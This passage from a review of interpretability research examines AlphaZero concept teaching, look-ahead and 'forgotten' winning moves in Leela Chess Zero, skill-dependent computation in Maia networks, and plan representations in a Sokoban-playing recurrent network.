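The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The PNAS version reports a standard error of 0.12 and describes the gain as statistically significant, but that standard error looks too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as uniform as possible, the standard error would be at least about 0.32. The average would then be 2.7 standard errors above zero, and a wider spread would lower that figure. Two of the four players account for eight of the 11 extra puzzles.

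A larger problem is that the trial had no control group, such as players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in Phase 2 and then attempted the same final puzzles. Schut and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the student networks but not on people, because they had little of the players' time and chose to use it to test more concepts. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two test phases guards against a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could still be easier by chance.

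Practice on a few dozen puzzles is unlikely to have made a world champion much stronger. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1.5 billion puzzle attempts by 3.1 million Chess.com users and found that people who had done more puzzles generally had higher puzzle ratings. But the average user did 490 puzzles in the year, and better players may do more of them. More plausibly, the grandmasters got used to the test. The positions came from a set where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the obvious move was often wrong. Phase 2 gave the players a chance to notice this.

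"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" acknowledges that the trial may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. It argues that elite players are harder to prime than weaker players because they already look for such moves routinely. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why one of the players found none of AlphaZero's moves in Phase 1. The paper calls the result a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

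*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, offers another explanation for the early failures. Strong players often see a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. For example, provoking a pawn to h6 is a familiar idea, but it is hard to see that the queen sacrifice works only afterwards. If so, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's calculation, which is the advantage the study was designed to set aside. The trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because AlphaZero's solutions come from its search.

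*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, asking the learner to predict how strongly a concept is present in a new position. For an AlphaZero concept, a player would have to judge which positions have a high v·z, so someone who finds good moves by calculation alone would fail.

People can also learn from a superhuman player without extracting concepts from it. Human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies, according to research cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). A trial should therefore compare concept discovery with studying the machine's games.

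### Finding concepts without labels

Outsiders cannot repeat this study on AlphaZero either, but the method needs only a network's activations and a search tree, and both are available for Leela. Later researchers have mostly worked on explaining moves in words instead.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested whether concept names help a player. They gave language models 100 Lichess puzzles and compared each kind of hint with no hint. Keywords such as "fork" typically made little difference, while descriptions of concrete plans improved play. The researchers warn that language models are imperfect substitutes for people, but the result suggests that the grandmasters may have gained more from AlphaZero's lines than they would have from a good name for the concept.

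In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) require every concept to have an explicit definition. A language model writes short programs that return true or false for a position, and the method keeps those that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, it picks the programs that best separate positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one. This resembles the contrast between AlphaZero's lines, but it uses the board position rather than a network's activations.

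Press and Golubev then tested the explanations on unseen positions, including similar ones in which the advantage had disappeared. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 29.6%, compared with 3.1% when they simply asked it for an explanation. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 60% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes an even split. Many of the programs describe familiar advantages, such as extra material or a pair of bishops. Everything the method finds has a definition, but it can find only what a language model proposes.

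Probes that use human labels have a similar limit. They can show that a network encodes king safety, but not how much it encodes that human concepts don't cover. In AlphaZero, the scores for most human concepts level off at about block 10, while Schut and colleagues found their candidate concepts in layers 19 and 23. A search without labels at least produces specific candidates that researchers can test. Such a search could still miss concepts, since Schut and colleagues looked only for sparse directions and assumed one concept per plan, although a plan may combine several.

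## Does Leela Chess Zero look ahead within a single evaluation?

A chess program with a tree search looks ahead by design, but it is less obvious whether the network guiding the search also looks ahead when it evaluates a position once. The probes for mate threats in AlphaZero could not settle this, since a network might recognise a weak back rank without working out any moves. Jenner and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by interfering with Leela's activations while it solved chess puzzles. In this research, a "move" is one player's turn (a ply or half-move), so the third move is the starting player's second turn.

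### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, Black's king is in the corner on h8 and White has a rook on d4. White's only winning move is a knight check on g6. Black has to capture the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate along the file.

A network could arrive at the knight move by a heuristic, by look-ahead or by search. A heuristic uses features of the current position. The knight move is often strong when the king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file, so a network could learn to rate it highly in such positions without calculating what follows. With look-ahead, the network represents the rook's later move to h4 and rates the knight move higher because of it. Search also compares different lines of play, such as the sacrifice and a quieter alternative. A network can look ahead without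 searching. In a post about the study, Jenner describes a network that works through one promising line and, if the line turns out badly, plays a move that is usually safe.

The study's definition of look-ahead is broad. In a podcast interview (Filan 2024, *38.3*), Jenner said the team would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for showing that the network represents likely future moves and uses them to choose the present one. At least two procedures fit that description, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. The network might start from the checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or it might start from several possible first moves and judge each by its best follow-up.

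### Puzzles that a smaller network cannot solve

The Leela network in the study has 15 layers, and at each layer it keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. It was trained to reproduce, in a single evaluation, the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so looking ahead would have helped. It computes a move's score only from the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them.

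Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, which makes it hard to construct altered versions of a puzzle. The researchers therefore trained the network a little further until it no longer relied on the earlier positions. This was their only change to the network, and it played as well as before.

The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both players. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve, the researchers used a second Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than the main one. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if the large one gave any of them less than 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was obvious and there was a definite third move to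 look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The team had first tried ordinary puzzles and found small, noisy effects, which became much clearer once they removed the puzzles that the small network could solve. The larger network is more likely to solve the remaining puzzles by looking ahead, but this is not guaranteed, because a network 280 times larger can also store many more heuristics.

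### Patching the square of the third move

Activation patching needs an altered version of each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They then looked for one that brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. In the example, the change put a piece on h6, between h4 and the king on h8. This blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works.

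They then patched each square at each layer in turn. In the early layers, patching h6, the only square where the two inputs differ, had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, an empty square where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it came from g6, where the network computes the score of the knight move.

The same pattern holds on average over the whole set. At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowers the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers set aside the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, then found which of the other 61 squares had the largest effect when patched in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This comparison is demanding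 because it uses the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle. The results were similar when the researchers measured the value head's estimate of the chance of winning instead of the probability of the right move.

The square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, which is surprising if the network works through the line move by move. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing it wouldn't make the first move worse. For instance, White's check would be no worse if Black could not capture the knight. The effects also vary widely between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show almost no effect even after the filtering. He said he could explain many of these cases individually but would understand if readers were not convinced.

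### Attention heads that connect the moves

Information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. The network has 360 attention heads that could carry it. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect.

Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from the first square to the second. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in this head carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square (h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers call this moving information "backward in time", although the whole computation happens before any move is played.

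They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The result is striking because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights, and this one was chosen from the squares of the expected line. In most puzzles, however, the fall was smaller, so the network must often find the right move without relying heavily on this connection.

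Other heads seem to carry information forward, from a future move to its consequences. The researchers inspected the attention weights in random positions and found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that mostly connect squares a bishop's move apart and 29 that mostly connect squares a rook's move apart. A rook head, for example, could help establish that a rook on h4 would attack the king on h8.

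To test this, they identified the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. They left the connection back to its starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not what the piece would do next. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so the network still had later moves to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

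This is good evidence that the network uses information about what a particular piece could do from its future square. It doesn't show that these heads exist for that purpose, since a network also needs information about what its rooks attack in the present position.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results show that the third move's square holds important information, but not that the information identifies the move. For that, the researchers trained a probe modelled on head 12. It takes the square of the first move from Leela's own output and gives every square y on the board a score for being the target of the third move:

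score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(g6))

Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations for square y, and g6 is the first move's square in the example. U and V are learned tables of numbers that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose the short lists had only two numbers each, with (1, 1) for g6, (2, 1) for h4 and (1, 0) for another square. Then h4 would score 3 and the other square 1. If these were the only two candidates, the probe would convert the scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from.

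The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy generally rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. A probe of this kind reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, the same control as for Othello-GPT.

The probe shows only that the third move can be decoded from the network's activations. Jenner told Filan he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about how the network works based on this evidence alone. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but so do other changes of similar size. The team also had no result showing that adding a direction makes the network choose a different line. The evidence that the network *uses* future moves therefore comes from the patching and attention experiments, which require more interpretation.

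*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that a separate team repeated all three analyses. With the same filters, they got 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90%. They found similar patterns in puzzles where the network's last layers override the correct solution. This makes a simple error unlikely, but the team used the same network and built on the original code, so their work doesn't show that other chess networks look ahead.

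### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. In a line of seven moves, the player who starts moves four times and the opponent three.

Patching the fifth move's square reduced the odds of the right first move in most groups of puzzles, but how much depended on the geometry of the line. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved and the fifth move then went to a different square. It was weak when the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The effects followed the same order for the third move, and partly for the seventh. In some groups, head 12 in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. The network therefore seems to reuse the same mechanism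 for moves at different distances into the future, as a general procedure for looking ahead would.

Other results suggest more specialised mechanisms. Head 12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more important in lines that don't. Cruz describes the shared mechanism as general pattern matching, but concedes that the experiments cannot show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

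The evidence for the seventh move is weak. It comes from about 2,200 puzzles chosen with a looser filter, because long puzzles are rare. Patching had only a small effect, and in the one group for which Cruz gives detailed probe results, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Probes decoded the opponent's replies much more accurately, but patching the squares of those replies had no strong effect, and nobody has shown that the network uses them.

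Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play. The test used puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the moves that followed were clear in both lines. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and the other conditions. Patching the first move's square in one line consistently raised the odds of the other line, and patching the third move's square often did too.

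Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose the two moves start at 50% and 45%, with 5% left for all other moves. If patching lowers the second move's score enough to reduce its weight from 45 to 17, the first move rises to 50/72, or about 69%, although nothing about the first line has changed.

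The result suggests that future squares in both lines matter in the same position, which goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues showed. It doesn't show that any part of the network compares the lines before the final step, which weighs the scores of all moves against each other. In the undecided puzzles, head 12 seemed to process each line separately. The head connected squares from different lines only in a few puzzles that Cruz built by hand, where either of two first moves led to checkmate.

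An informal test that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing search. It used specially prepared puzzles in which two different first moves led to checkmate. The network still estimated that it was winning when the researchers interfered with one of these moves, but the estimate dropped when they interfered with both. This would make sense if the network computed something like "either this line wins or that one does". The result is also less open to the objection about probabilities, because the value head doesn't divide its estimate among moves. However, the team tried the test on only a handful of puzzles and never turned it into a systematic experiment.

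### Could heuristics produce the same results?

When Jenner presented the study online, a commenter objected that the network could have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It might first learn that the knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

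A network with enough of these exceptions needs information about h4 to recognise the pattern, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move even if it never worked through the line. The same objection applies to head 12. The knight move's score depends only on the knight's starting square and g6, so information about h4 has to reach one of those squares whether the network looks ahead or uses a stored pattern.

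The commenter thinks the important difference between looking ahead and using stored patterns is how well each generalises. A network that looks ahead could find that a bishop blocks the checkmate even if that defence never appeared in its training games, while a network with stored patterns would have to learn this exception from examples.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn the knight sacrifice for these exact squares, for their mirror image, for any capture on g6, or for a much wider class of attacks, and each step makes the rule more like a general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are active across a wide range of positions. The commenter objected that even a very broad pattern differs from calculating what happens in a new position.

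The commenter proposed an experiment to separate the two. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but the examples for the second task would leave out one type of checkmate. If the network looked ahead, it could follow its own chosen moves and recognise the missing type anyway. Jenner expected the network to recognise a narrow missing type whether or not it looked ahead, because the two tasks would share most of the network. A positive result might therefore not settle the dispute.

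The experiments count against the simplest heuristics, such as a preference for knight checks that ignores what happens on h4. They don't rule out that the network relies on a large collection of patterns spanning several moves, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm it uses. Researchers have traced the steps of planning more fully in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The first version of the Leela study called its findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, and the published version calls them "clear evidence". Both phrases are reasonable under the study's broad definition of look-ahead, but not under a stricter one that requires calculating an unfamiliar line step by step.

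### Sacrifices and ordinary positions

Removing the easy puzzles also changed the mix of puzzles in the study. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially hard for the small network.

In the other 17% of puzzles, most of the effects pointed in the same direction but were much weaker. The exception was head 12, where zeroing the weight between the squares of the third and first moves had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. The study's most precise result therefore applies mainly to sacrifices, and the head may do something else in other positions.

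All puzzles are also unusual positions. In Jenner's experience, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from consistently good decisions in ordinary ones. He told Filan that he suspects Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics have often already determined the move. If so, interfering with the look-ahead would not change the move, and experiments that measure only changes in the output could not detect the look-ahead.

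## When Leela finds the winning move internally, why does it sometimes play another?

The look-ahead experiments used only puzzles that Leela solves, so they could not show whether the network ever finds the right move and then plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same 15-layer network layer by layer and reports thousands of puzzles in which this happens.

### Reading a move from every layer

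The policy head normally receives only the last layer's activations. To see which move ranks highest at an earlier layer, the researchers switch off everything the later layers would add and pass the result to the unchanged policy head. This technique, called the *logit lens*, gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. Unlike a probe, it has no weights of its own, so it cannot learn the right moves from labelled examples. But training fitted the policy head to the last layer, so it might not decode earlier layers accurately.

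To check the readings, the researchers held a tournament in which each layer, from 0 to 14, always played its most probable move.

| Moves read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the network's output) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 11 and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 points.

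### A mate in two that the last layers discard

In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. At layer 0, this move already has a probability of 46%, but three losing queen captures get nearly all the rest, so the network seems merely to favour captures at that stage. By layer 12, the right move has 88%. It then drops to 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the output, where the top move is a queen retreat to c8 that leaves Black with a lost position.

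The researchers call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They used the same kind of filters as the original look-ahead study, and also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves more than 50% probability when it reached that position. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

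This definition of a forgotten puzzle is loose, because a crude preference for captures will sometimes pick the right move at some layer. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. It loses first place only in that layer's *feed-forward* step, which follows attention in every layer and processes each square separately.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

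Signs of look-ahead also appear in puzzles the network fails to solve. Patching the square of the third move still has an unusually large effect, and probes identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the single connection in head 12 of layer 12 that links the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still raises the right move's probability, but not enough for the network to play it.

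Another test measured how often the solution depends on this connection, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and layer 13 still preferred the right move. Cutting the connection displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in only 9.8%. When the researchers also cut a similar connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, since the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore produces many of the forgotten solutions, though heuristics may produce others.

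### A preference for safety

In the forgotten puzzles, the right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, though that figure is inflated because the filters favour sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

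In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network plays. But this compares two later positions, so it doesn't show that the network detects the win before moving. In the forgotten puzzles, the average winning chance from the value head is only 21.6% before the move and 75.6% after the right move. In solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, the winning chance is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

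To find out what the late layers favour, the researchers measured how each layer's choice of moves would change Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety:

preference for c = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 25% to a move that lowers it by 40. Its preference for king safety is then 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the king of the side to move and reducing the opponent's threats.

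The researchers then steered against this shift by computing the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for a concept and pushing the activations the opposite way. The best setting, at layer 13, weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. In the general set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and lost 129 it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. It also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

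This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors, but the steering does more than undo an override, since it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Nearly all solutions to the forgotten puzzles are checks, captures or sacrifices, so any push towards such moves should help. However, three of the four safety concepts worked better than their link to these types of move would predict. The fourth, the safety of the network's own king, did only slightly better. How the network implements the preference is still unknown.

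When the researchers ran the tree search that the network is trained to match, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move in the forgotten puzzles, so the training goal itself is not at fault. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works in most training positions and also applies it in rare ones where it fails. That would also explain how the last layer can lose the right move in so many puzzles and still add 600 points.

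### Sparse features and a missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues traced individual moves through BT4, a different Leela network. Transcoders cover only the feed-forward steps, so the team also trained sparse features for attention, each of which carries one kind of information between squares. The players who rated the transcoder's features gave the attention features a somewhat lower average score for consistency, 3.73 out of 5, perhaps because they could not see which squares the information came from.

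The team uses explicit rules to score each description on *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the description, and recall is the share of cases fitting the description in which the feature is active.

| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Landing square of the network's top move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
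| Square an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook gives check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

Low recall may mean that several features share a concept, each covering some of the cases.

In the team's main example, White can give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen, which no black piece can take. Yet the network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

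The network represents the facts that make the move checkmate. Three attention features represent the bishop's control of h7 from d3, and cutting that link lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.4%. Black also has a rook on f7, but a knight on g7 blocks its path to h7. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

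White's pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but it strongly affects whether Leela plays it. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature that marks this pawn, the mate's probability jumped to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. They explain that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, which favours slower moves over the forced win.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. One feature depends on whether the queen seems protected, but steering against it raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the pawn capture's probability by 3.2 points. Both effects are far too small to explain a jump of 62 points. The example shows that an irrelevant detail can outweigh an immediate mate, but it doesn't show why this happens.

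### Candidate moves in parallel

A human player who sees a mate in one stops considering other moves, but Leela's network seems to have no such step. Lin and colleagues took the network's top two moves in many positions and found the 100 features that most affected each move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, an overlap of 7.05% when the number of shared features is divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when the network clearly favored one move and 8.39% when it favored neither.

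The two sets also had little influence on each other. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in the same set by an average of 67.1%, but those in the other move's set by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network works on candidate moves in parallel. From layer to layer, the important features gather on the squares where each move starts and ends. The policy head contributes to this by scoring a move from those two squares alone.

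The overlap was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square. This suggests that the team counted the same feature on two squares as two features. If so, two moves could depend on the same kind of calculation in different places and still appear to share no features. The result supports the idea that Leela processes each move separately, but not that it uses a different method for each.

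Parallel processing helps to explain how Leela can find a checkmate and still play another move. If it builds up support for each move separately and compares the scores only at the end, finding that one move gives checkmate doesn't automatically cancel the support for the others.

### Networks that imitate weaker players

Leela is trained to play well, so its errors are failures. Maia, by contrast, is a family of networks that predict human players' moves, including their mistakes. Their inputs include a player's rating, so researchers can vary the strength of play while keeping the position and the weights fixed.

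In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating, so the weaker play does not come from losing information about these concepts.

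The researchers then retrained only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%. Without any retraining, amplifying sparse features related to the concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

At low ratings, the activations therefore contain enough information to find most of the best moves, but the network may not have already found them, as Leela's middle layers had. The new output layers did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, except at the lowest ratings. Each may have learned a narrow rule, such as moving a threatened piece to safety, that suits the positions it trained on. The 172 concepts also describe only the current position, so the probes cannot show whether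 the network calculates what happens after a blunder.

A study of the newer Maia-3 suggests that the rating also changes the calculation itself. Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 on the same design as Leela's transformers. They represent the rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. A rating of 1000 is 80% weak and 20% strong, while 2500 is half and half. The largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves. In a preliminary analysis, they also found sparse features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved.

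In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled each of the 128 attention heads in a smaller, eight-layer Maia-3 at ratings from 700 to 2500. He measured how much each head affected a move's score, then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these effects. For example, if the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average is (2×3 + 6×1)/4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

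Litman found a similar pattern for knight forks that attack the king and queen, where the average depth increased by 0.88 layers as the rating rose. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as important. Confidence alone cannot explain the shift, because the average depth also increased for blunders, which became less likely at higher ratings.

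The two Maia studies are compatible, because a network can detect at every rating that a piece is under attack but use its later heads more at high ratings. Jiao and colleagues also point out that retraining the output layer shows what the activations can support but doesn't show where the network normally adjusts its strength.

### From computing a move to playing it

An intervention that changes the output shows that the network uses a piece of information, but not that the information decides the move. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, one look-ahead connection raises the right move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8%, and the network still retreats its queen. To show that a network acts on what it computes, researchers therefore need to count how often the computation changes the chosen move, including in positions where the network fails. The original look-ahead study left those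 positions out, and forgotten puzzles make up more than a quarter of the solved and forgotten puzzles combined.

A bad move doesn't show that the network lacks the information to find a better one. If steering or retraining corrects the move, that doesn't show that the network already preferred the better one, because both methods use knowledge of which answers are right and can add a preference the network did not have.

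Whether Leela misses the winning move also depends on whether the network plays alone or as part of the whole chess program. By definition, the network alone plays the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. The whole program, which adds a tree search, found the right move in 53.7% of them when the search could evaluate eight positions and in 99.1% when it could evaluate 2,048.

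## Can a game-playing network learn a complete planning procedure?

The Leela experiments show that a network can use information about future moves, but not how it works those moves out. Researchers have come closer to a step-by-step account in a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a single-player puzzle. The player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can't be moved, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

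The network follows a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It learned by trial and error on 900,000 levels, gaining points for placing boxes and finishing levels and losing a little for every step. It had no built-in search program or model of how moves change the board. Unlike Leela, it is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The activations form a grid that matches the board, so every square has its own list of numbers in each layer.

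### A plan drawn on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that such a network would plan square by square. They trained linear probes for two concepts: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the network does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after a level ended.

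Each probe takes as input only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over the five answers so that the many "never" squares don't dominate. In the second layer, the probe for box pushes scores about 0.93, compared with about 0.52 for a probe given the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours. This comparison slightly favours the network, because a square's activations can contain information from the whole board, which the raw-input probe doesn't get.

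Probes for the player's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even when they used a whole layer's activations. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves.

On most boards the arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several often grow at once. In one level, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target, but the box would block the corridor and cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the network first plans to send two boxes to the same target, then switches one of them to another. The researchers built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples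 show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

In some levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after play had begun, and the arrows shifted to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only some levels.

### Forcing the network onto another route

To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and added the direction for the long route's first step to the activations on the square where that route begins. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

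| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Like the test with edited Othello boards, this one requires a specific change in behaviour, not just worse play. The levels are simple, though, and each set of 200 consists of 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

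The effect is weaker on hard levels from the standard collection. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried to redirect single pushes on these levels and succeeded in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. Redirecting the player's steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. The box routes seem to be the main plan, and the player's path largely follows from them. The researchers also suggest that changing one square leaves the rest of the old plan in place, so the network receives contradictory information.

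### Extra time to think

The 2019 work had already found that the network solves more levels if it has to stand still for the first few steps. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, six such *thinking steps* raised the success rate by 4.7%. The probes show that during these steps the arrows become a better prediction of what the network will eventually do, which may explain the improvement.

Bush and colleagues tested this with levels in which one box and target sit at the far end of a corridor and a second box stands beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box straight onto its target looks attractive but seals the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to do so when the corridor length was 14. The delay makes sense if the network has to extend a route back from the far end before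 the route can affect the first push. The benefit from thinking steps appeared at about the same time in training as the arrows, though many abilities improve together early in training.

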